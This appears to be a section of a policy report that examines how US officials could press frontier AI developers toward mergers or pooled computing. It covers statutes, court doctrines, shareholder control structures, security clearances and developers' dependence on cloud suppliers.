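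Title III provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, and officials have used it freely. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. But the sums are small beside the value of the leading developers. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, about 2% of Anthropic's value at its listing, and wanted more than half of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. An offer from this fund would matter mainly to a developer in financial trouble.

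The Defense Production Act's section on voluntary agreements is probably its most useful part for a government that wants developers to pool their work. It lets officials bring competitors together to plan for a defence need, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Trump invoked this section for makers of munitions in June 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* noted that the section allows cooperation that authorities might otherwise consider anti-competitive.

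A similar agreement could plausibly cover shared data centres or a joint training run without any new law. But each company must choose to join, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Agreements also expire after five years unless officials renew them, so they suit pooled computing power much better than a merger, which is hard to undo.

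### Emergency, export and purchasing powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to freeze a Saudi company's SpaceX shares, but not to choose an American company's owners.

Presidents can also block or undo foreign purchases of American companies. Congress went further in 2024 with a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. This is perhaps the closest recent American law has come to an ordered merger, but it took an act of Congress, it applied to a foreign owner, and ByteDance could look for its own buyer. None of the five leading American developers has a foreign parent.

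Two older laws let the president seize certain property. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 authorises the president to seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. These may include computers and servers, although Bullock and colleagues think officials are unlikely to use the law this way. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, but it is uncertain whether a data centre that trains models counts as such a plant. Under either law, the government would hold the equipment while the owner kept its shares.

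Export control law has no provision on ownership either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which exports need a licence, and when a company needs one to share technology with foreign nationals in the United States. But the Act gives officials unusual freedom, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in June 2026 the department applied controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models, and rescinded the controls by the end of the month while lawmakers were still asking about the legal basis.

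Two purchasing statutes let the government designate a supplier a supply-chain risk. 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if it finds a risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert them. Officials must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. 41 U.S.C. 4713 lets other agencies exclude a supplier of information technology, but they must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon used these powers against it in early 2026.

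A developer could lose its government work under either statute, but officials would struggle to tie that loss to a merger. If an official offered to drop Alder's designation once it merged with Birch, Alder could use the offer in court as evidence that sabotage was never the real concern. Tying the designation to a merger would make sense only if the risk came from Alder's owners, for instance a foreign investor whom the merger would remove.

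Unless Congress passes a new law, a merger must therefore come through conditions. Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing powers could not support even a full licensing system for frontier models, which is a smaller step than a merger.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed going further, with a bill that would have the Energy Department draw up options, including nationalisation, but not carry them out. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) seems to overstate the bill when it reads it as letting the department nationalise dangerous models.

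A proposal by Representative Pramila Jayapal might give the government more leverage, although it aims to break up power in the industry. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. Refusing to renew a charter would be among the largest threats the government could make, and a future Congress could attach very different conditions to charters.

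### How far conditions can go

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had considered and rejected a similar seizure power in 1947. An order to OpenAI and Anthropic to merge would run into the same objection. But *Youngstown* would do little to protect a company that receives a hint about its export licence, because Congress did give officials power over licences.

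The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, usually market value, when it takes private property for public use. Courts interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private redevelopment project. If a statute authorized it, the government could probably take one developer's property and give it to another, as long as it paid.

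The government generally owes nothing when it declines to place another order, because a company has no property right in future contracts. Courts have partly limited this power through the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit altogether. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency agreed to let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Supreme Court held that such a condition must relate to the harm that would have justified refusing the permit. By that reasoning, officials could not demand Alder's shares in return for a permit to build a data centre.

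The doctrine gives a company less protection against a demand to merge. Courts have applied the *Nollan* test mainly to land permits, not to export licences or defence contracts. Alder's owners would receive cash or shares in the combined company, so they might be unable to show that the government had taken anything from them. The Constitution also contains no right to remain a separate company.

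Winning the legal argument might not help much either. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80% of the company in return. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. In 2015 a federal judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court rejected the claim altogether, holding that only AIG could bring it, and AIG had decided not to sue. A developer's board that had accepted a merger to win back a licence would also have reason not to sue.

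Officials might press a developer's suppliers instead. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, urged them to cut ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the NRA's allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

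Anthropic could rely on *Vullo* if officials told Amazon to stop renting computers to Anthropic because of what Amodei writes about AI policy. Anthropic would have a harder case if officials told Amazon that the country needed its chips for one national project, since that demand would have nothing to do with speech. Anthropic would also have to prove that officials had threatened Amazon and not just asked, which is difficult when a supplier wants to stay on good terms with the government.

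### Antitrust law as obstacle and inducement

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars a merger that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review large mergers in advance and can sue to stop them. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of the percentage market shares of all companies in the market. They presume harm to competition if the total after a merger is above 1,800 and the merger has raised it by more than 100.

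If each of the five leading developers had 20% of the market, the sum of their squared shares would be 5 × 20², or 2,000. A merger of two of them would raise it by 800, to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. The real shares are unequal and lawyers would argue about how to define the market, but a merger of two leading developers would probably exceed both limits.

Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a merger that officials want, but it also lets them offer a promise not to sue, which costs them no money. The promise is valuable to owners who already want to merge, especially if they expect higher profits with one rival fewer, but it does little for owners who would rather stay independent.

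Federal officials can also threaten to enforce the law. Alphabet is more vulnerable to such threats than most developers because it lost federal antitrust cases over search in 2024 and advertising technology in 2025.

The promise not to sue offers limited protection because state attorneys general can bring their own cases. New York, California and other states sued in June 2019 to block the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint. They continued after the Justice Department settled the following month, but lost in 2020. Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states this November, including Texas and Ohio, as Lau and colleagues reported. European and British authorities could also investigate a merger of companies that sell in their markets.

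A later administration can challenge a completed merger. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and the company did not win the case until November 2025.

Courts will sometimes accept a merger that would harm competition if one of the companies is about to fail and has no better buyer. The legal obstacle is therefore smallest when a developer is in financial trouble, which is also when government money has the most influence.

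Only Congress could give the companies firm protection, and this autumn's debate has been about letting them slow development together, which is much narrower than a merger. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to do this, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to digging a moat against new competitors, NDTV Profit reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that his company did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

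Ferguson was objecting to cooperation between companies that would stay separate, so he would have even more reason to object to a merger. But Trump dismissed two Democratic FTC commissioners in 2025, so a chair who opposed a merger the president wanted could not be sure of keeping his job.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a limited exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance to reduce serious security risks from AI, such as theft by a hostile state, help with weapons or loss of human control. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. Companies could also agree to delay training or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no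 more than an insubstantial part of what they did had any other purpose.

The bill does not mention mergers, and a merger could hardly pass that last test, since the merged company would share its revenue, customers and research. Lending a rival some chips for security tests might qualify, but pooling chips to train a better product would not. The bill would therefore help companies slow down together without merging, which would slightly weaken the safety case for a merger.

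Banks and Schiff introduced the bill on 23 July, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Senator Schiff's office (2026) listed Google among its supporters. The senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill before negotiations over it, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Industry groups were still lobbying over the final version in November, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*, so negotiators could still remove the exemption. If Congress passes neither bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, both will lapse.

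### Whose consent a merger needs

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, each company's board must approve a merger agreement, and then holders of a majority of the votes normally must too. A joint venture or an agreement to pool computing power usually needs approval only from the board, or even just the chief executive. Officials who wanted developers to pool their work would therefore have fewer people to persuade than officials who wanted a merger.

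At most of these companies, voting power is not proportional to economic ownership. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) describes how founders have sold most of the economic value to outsiders and kept control through special shares. The details of these arrangements determine where a government would apply pressure.

| Developer | Who can approve or stop a merger | On whom pressure would fall |
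|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust whose Class T share lets it appoint most directors, and a founders' company whose Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes | The trustees and the founders |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% and appoints every director | The foundation's directors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board, and founders whose Class B shares carry ten votes each | Alphabet's executives, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
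| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 13% of the stock and 61% of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through his control of SpaceX | Musk |

At Anthropic, neither special share has a claim on the company's profits. The founders' company can decide almost any shareholder vote alone, but a merger must first get through a board on which the trust's appointees have a majority, so both groups would have to agree. The founders also own ordinary shares, so a threat to Anthropic's revenue would put their own money at risk. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so that threat might influence them less than an argument that a merger would make AI safer. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of the highest price, which would make it easier for them to defend either accepting or rejecting a merger.

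In considering a merger, the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to weigh both its charitable mission and its finances, since most of its wealth is its stake in the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the foundation's restructuring in 2025 and would probably examine a merger that ended its right to appoint the company's board. A president can't dismiss these state officials, so they might still oppose a merger even if the government had won over the foundation's directors.

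Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could move their AI developers into a joint venture, probably without a shareholder vote. Page and Brin together have had just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could support or overrule its board. DeepMind is based in London, and a 2021 law on national security and investment lets the British government review changes of control over AI businesses there.

Zuckerberg and Musk could each decide on a merger almost alone. According to regulatory filings from before SpaceX's stock market listing, Musk held about 79% of the votes with roughly 42% of the equity, and he still runs the company. A government needs to persuade only one person, and it can use anything he wants from it as leverage. That includes business unrelated to AI, such as SpaceX's satellite launches for the Pentagon. But a founder with a majority of the votes can also refuse without fear that other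 shareholders will remove him.

### Seizing only the controlling shares

In an article published on 10 November, shortly before Anthropic's listing, Porcaro suggests that a government might not need anyone's consent to take control of a company. He starts with a hypothetical company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or get the same control by seizing 51% for $102 million. If a few special shares carried control but no claim on profits, it could seize only those.

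Anthropic fits this description almost perfectly. Whoever holds the Class T and Class F shares can choose the whole board. Porcaro doubts that a court would set the price of the two shares at zero, since control is worth something, but he thinks it could be far below the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic was then hoping to list. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, and he thinks they might have a surprisingly weak claim to compensation because Anthropic had warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

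Porcaro concedes that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave and a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach. The need for a statute is a larger obstacle than he suggests. He mentions *Youngstown* only in passing, in discussing the invented company, but it applies fully here. No power described above lets a president take shares in a solvent American company, so Congress would have to pass a law first. A Congress willing to do that could also set the price, and pension funds that own the stock would lobby it.

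The controlling shares might also lose their special voting rights when they changed hands. Meta's high-vote shares, for instance, convert to ordinary shares on most transfers. A developer could adopt a similar rule for its controlling shares, and a court would have to decide whether a seizure counted as a transfer. If it did, the government would have paid for the shares without gaining control of the company.

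The low price also depends on Anthropic's unusual structure. Zuckerberg's controlling shares are worth about 13% of Meta, so seizing them would cost about 13% of the company's value even if the shares kept their votes. At OpenAI, the government would have to take the right to appoint directors from the foundation, which is a charity.

Ordinary shareholders might have a better claim than Porcaro allows. They accepted the risk that a trust with a public purpose might overrule them, but they did not clearly accept that a government might run the company for its own ends. If the government made Anthropic sell itself cheaply to a rival, shareholders could argue that it had taken the value of their shares as well, and the compensation it owed might approach the full price of the company.

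A merger would also require control of the other company, or its agreement. Seizing Anthropic's two shares would let the government vote for a merger with OpenAI, but the OpenAI Foundation could still refuse. The seizure would be more useful as a threat to Anthropic's founders, who would lose control of the company and receive far less than its full value. If Congress passed a law allowing the seizure, the founders might prefer a merger that left them some say in how the combined company was run.

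## Filings and contract records on government work, clearances and cloud partners

Officials can withhold contracts and security approvals from an AI developer, and they can pressure the companies that rent computers to it. The damage would depend on the developer's finances. Government work accounts for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue and about a fifth of SpaceX's, according to company filings and federal spending records. Anthropic has promised to pay its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, so pressure on those suppliers could hurt it far more than losing a government contract.

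### What the records show and leave out

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, is the most detailed public record of a frontier developer. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. It has 335 pages, 94 of them about risks (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*). Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so its figures are more reliable than those in a press release. Fear of these lawsuits also leads companies to list every danger they can think of, so a warning in the risk section is weak evidence that the danger is likely.

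SpaceX published its S-1 in May. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and Altman has said it won't list this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Outsiders therefore learn about OpenAI mostly from other companies. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. Anthropic was in the same position until October. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings that named it between 1 January and 17 July, all by other companies.

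Federal spending records list a contract's buyer, dates and value. A contract has a ceiling, which is the most the agency may spend, and obligations, which are the sums it has committed so far. When the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, it committed about $2 million at signing.

Agencies leave classified contracts out of the public records. Resale hides more of the spending. An agency that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest, so the records show a purchase from Amazon. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for a nominal $1, so a whole department could come to rely on a model while the records showed almost no spending.

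The records are probably more complete for SpaceX, because agencies usually pay it directly. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) describes it as "almost always the prime contractor" on its government work. Space Odyssey Hub, a weak source, puts federal commitments to SpaceX at about $3.8 billion for fiscal 2024, close to the $3.9 billion in government revenue that SpaceX's filing implies for 2025.

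### Government revenue at each company

Accounting rules require a US company to disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, and they treat the federal government as one customer. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta disclose no such customer, so the government's share of revenue must be below 10% at each, and may be much smaller.

| Company | Total revenue | US government revenue |
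|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly $4.6 billion (2025) | Below 1%, or less than $46 million |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025, from press reports) | Not public |
| SpaceX, including SpaceXAI | $18.7 billion (2025) | 20.9%, or about $3.9 billion |
| Alphabet | About $403 billion (2025) | Below 10%, or less than $40 billion |
| Meta | About $201 billion (2025) | Below 10%, or less than $20 billion |
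| Microsoft | About $282 billion (year to June 2025) | Below 10%, or less than $28 billion |
| Amazon | About $717 billion (2025) | Below 10%, or less than $72 billion |

Anthropic's share comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). It covers contracts with government agencies, so it may leave out sales through cloud companies. Even if those sales were five times as large as the direct contracts, the total would stay below 6%.

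SpaceX's share is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026), which also shows that it fell from 25.2% in 2023. Most of this money pays for rockets and satellites. The AI unit, which includes the social network X, brought in only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Officials who wanted something from SpaceXAI could still threaten the launch business, because Musk controls both.

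After Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cut. SpaceX depends heavily on the government, which also depends on SpaceX.

According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), SpaceX warned investors that it could lose federal business if its relationship with the government soured. It also warned that foreign and commercial customers might avoid a company that looks "closely aligned" with the US government.

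A government that buys enough of a product can decide which companies survive. *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem* gives the example of infant formula in the United States, where a federal food programme accounts for more than half of purchases and the company that wins a state's contract can take roughly 84% of that state's market. The federal government does not have this power over AI developers through purchasing alone, because businesses and consumers buy nearly everything the developers sell.

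### The Pentagon's $200 million awards

In July 2025, a month after OpenAI's award, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military prototypes. The sums are small for these companies. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $200 million every 26 hours.

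The awards mattered more as a way into the Pentagon. In December 2025 it opened an AI service for its roughly three million staff, first with Google's Gemini models and later with others. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Having several suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish one of them.

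Losing commercial customers could hurt Anthropic much more than losing the contract. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports Anthropic's claim that it could lose billions of dollars. Anthropic made that claim while seeking quick relief in its legal fight over the designation, so it had a reason to stress the harm.

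The claim is still plausible. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers accounted for roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On average, each brought in more than five times as much as all of Anthropic's government contracts combined. If one of the five also sold to the Pentagon and dropped Claude as a precaution, Anthropic would lose more revenue than if every agency stopped buying from it.

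### How a company obtains a facility clearance

A developer that wants a facility clearance goes through six main steps:

1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the company for a particular piece of classified work. A company can't apply on its own.
2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for the Pentagon and many other agencies, checks the sponsor's reasons and collects records on the company's owners, directors, debts and foreign income.
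3. The company signs a security agreement with the government and appoints officials to protect classified material and watch for disloyal staff.
4. DCSA investigates the people in charge. The top executive and the security officials need clearances at the company's level, and the board can formally exclude directors who don't need access.
5. DCSA examines whether foreigners own, control or influence the company.
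6. If DCSA is satisfied, it grants the clearance. It then inspects the company from time to time, and the company must report important changes, such as a new foreign shareholder.

A developer's clearance exists to support classified contracts, so if an agency cancels the developer's only one, DCSA can end the clearance. The developer would then need another sponsor before it could return to classified work.

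The company also sponsors its employees for their own clearances. The government investigates their finances, foreign contacts and conduct, which can take many months, and decides whether to trust them with Secret or Top Secret information. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which rules out many AI researchers. An employee who changes jobs can usually regain access without a full new investigation if another cleared employer sponsors them within two years. If the government withdrew Alder's facility clearance, Alder's cleared engineers would therefore have a reason to move to Birch. If they did, Birch would gain part of what a merger would have brought it, without the government having to negotiate with anyone.

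The model also has to run on a network that officials have approved for classified information. The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Impact Level 6 covers information up to Secret. A security official approves each system and can withdraw the approval. Developers normally install their models on classified cloud services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have already built. Anthropic first reached Secret networks in 2024 through Amazon and the software company Palantir. A developer can therefore keep its own clearance and still lose its classified customers if officials remove its model from the network or the cloud company stops hosting it.

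Losing all these approvals would directly cost Anthropic at most the small share of its revenue that came from government agencies, but it could cost SpaceX, which launches spy satellites, a large part of $3.9 billion a year.

Officials have wide discretion over clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to one, and courts have rarely questioned a denial since. Courts are less willing to accept open retaliation. In 2025, federal judges in Washington blocked presidential orders against four law firms, including provisions suspending their lawyers' clearances, and the government appealed. A developer that lost its clearance for refusing to merge might have a similar case if officials had put the reason in writing.

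### Whether a review could remove an investor

Clearance reviews are better suited to forcing out an investor than to forcing a merger. A company must disclose on DCSA's form any foreign holding of 5% or more of any class of its shares, as well as foreign directors, loans and large foreign customers. If the foreign influence worries DCSA, the company has to reduce it or go without the clearance.

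DCSA has several remedies that let a foreign investor keep its money in a company, and the choice depends on the investor's power. If the investor has no right to choose a director, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified work may be enough. If it has a board seat but not control, the company can sign an agreement that puts cleared American directors in charge of security. If it controls the company, it may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens whom DCSA approves.

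The government can go further through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases. In 2019 the committee pressed the Chinese company Beijing Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which held sensitive user data, and Kunlun sold it the next year. Officials could put similar pressure on the Emirati investors in OpenAI or on Humain, the Saudi backer of xAI.

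Suppose a foreign fund owns 6% of Alder, the invented developer worth $1,000 billion. If the fund has to sell its $60 billion stake quickly at a 10% discount, it loses $6 billion, while Alder's other owners lose almost nothing. Those owners would probably ask the fund to sell to protect $10 billion in government contracts, but the threat of losing those contracts could not make them accept a merger that cost them $150 billion.

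The legal argument for demanding that a foreign owner leave is also easier, because a review of foreign influence is about who owns the company. An official could try to present a merger as the remedy, since joining an equally large Birch would cut the fund's stake from 6% to 3%. But if the fund sold a fifth of its shares, its stake would fall to 4.8%, below the disclosure level, and Alder could remain independent.

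These reviews give officials much less influence over American shareholders. Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and they could also do it the most harm by withholding computing power.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised their suppliers

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations through 2045, mostly for computing, in the 10 November amendment to its S-1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first public version left the total blank, and outside estimates ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Those estimates were lower partly because they counted different things.

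Anthropic's commitments to cloud companies differ mainly in who can end them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the cancellation terms.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy it |
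| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a similar breach, or in part if Microsoft never delivers the capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

SpaceXAI can also leave on 90 days' notice, which makes its agreements the easiest to use against Anthropic.

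Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity using Google's chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It has also begun Anthropic Direct, a plan in which partners provide the land, power and operations and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the plan's five-year lease payments at $125.2 billion. The plan is meant to reduce reliance on suppliers that also compete with Anthropic, but it makes Anthropic newly dependent on Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic and may provide up to $42 billion in financing for it.

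OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and newspapers reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. It signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon that November and expanded it by $100 billion when Amazon invested in February 2026. In late 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI has no public S-1, so outsiders can't tell how much of this it could cancel.

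Losing customers hurts a developer more when its bills are fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's commitments with customers who can leave at any time. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If government hostility drove away a tenth of its customers' spending, Anthropic would lose almost $7 billion a year and still owe most of those bills. Amodei has said that this is why he plans for growth near the bottom of the expected range. Anthropic also has about $132 billion in cash and investments to draw on in a bad year.

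### How officials could reach a developer through its suppliers

Officials who wanted to pressure an AI developer through its cloud supplier would start with something the supplier needs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028, and they also need export licences, construction permits and fair treatment in antitrust cases. The FTC's monopoly case against Amazon has been in court since 2023, and the agency could offer to settle it on generous terms.

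The supplier would then have to act against the developer. If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic, it would probably be breaking its contract and would free Anthropic from the minimum payments. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey a formal order under the Act, but an official's phone call gives Amazon no such protection.

Amazon could pressure Anthropic more quietly, probably without breaking a contract, by refusing to provide capacity beyond what it has promised, promoting its own models ahead of Claude, or sharing what it knows with officials. Refusing extra capacity would hurt Anthropic quickly, because the company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely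 affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models as well as renting it computing capacity. They brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That was about $7.8 billion. If a cloud company dropped Anthropic, some of the customers who buy through it would buy directly from Anthropic instead, but others would probably choose another model already available through their cloud account.

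The suppliers would also lose a great deal. Google and Amazon each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, The Tech Portal reported, so a 10% fall in that price would cost each more than $10 billion. That exceeds the ceiling of the Pentagon cloud contract they share with two other companies. A threat to government cloud work would therefore not be enough, and officials would need something larger, such as an antitrust settlement or export permission.

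SpaceX is Anthropic's most worrying supplier. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December, and will then pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or less than $1.9 billion a month. Replacing SpaceX's capacity within 90 days would be very difficult.

If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it would lose about $37 billion a year in payments, almost twice its total revenue in 2025 and more than nine times what it earned from the government that year. Musk might not lose the full amount, because chips are scarce and he could rent the data centres to someone else or use them to train SpaceXAI's own models. He also competes directly with Anthropic, so he would benefit if it were weaker. Of Anthropic's suppliers, he would have the strongest reasons to agree if officials asked him to end the contract.

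### Suppliers as buyers

Several suppliers would be natural buyers of a developer under pressure. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models, run large data centres and could pay partly in their own shares. Google and Amazon already own shares in Anthropic. Hindustan Times puts Amazon's stake at roughly 9%, based on Bloomberg's calculations from the S-1, which is below the figure of close to 15% that circulated at the time of the listing.

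Agreements with Anthropic limit Amazon's holding to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, but Zinner reports that each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits are a weak barrier to a larger holding. Amazon's lack of voting rights is a stronger barrier to control. Its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. A supplier could therefore own a much larger share of Anthropic's profits without gaining any say in how the founders run it.

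Further financing also gives suppliers influence. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and Amazon up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Anthropic's current cash is enough for it to do without this money. But if its revenue fell and its bills did not, a supplier could offer to forgive some of the minimum payments in return for a takeover. The government might then need only to approve the deal.

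Pooling computing power would be much easier to arrange than a takeover. Amazon and Microsoft each rent computers to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google runs chips for both Anthropic and DeepMind. A cloud company could move capacity from one developer to another without a vote by either's shareholders, though it would need a settlement with the developer that lost capacity or a government order. Officials who wanted one very large training run could start with these companies instead of asking two developers to merge.

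### The five tests applied

| Test | Government contracts | Clearances and approved networks | Cloud partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very small at Anthropic, large at SpaceX | About the same as the classified contracts they allow | Very large, covering both computing and sales |
| Substitutes | Commercial customers | None for classified work | Other clouds, but slowly while chips are scarce |
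| Official discretion | Wide for new awards | Wide, unless a company can prove retaliation | Indirect, because officials must first move the supplier |
| Credibility | High against a replaceable supplier, low against SpaceX's launches | Similar to contracts | Doubtful for Google and Amazon, higher for SpaceX |
| Tie to a merger | Possible through demands for capacity no single company has | Good for removing a foreign investor, poor for a merger | Good for pooling, possible for a sale to the supplier |

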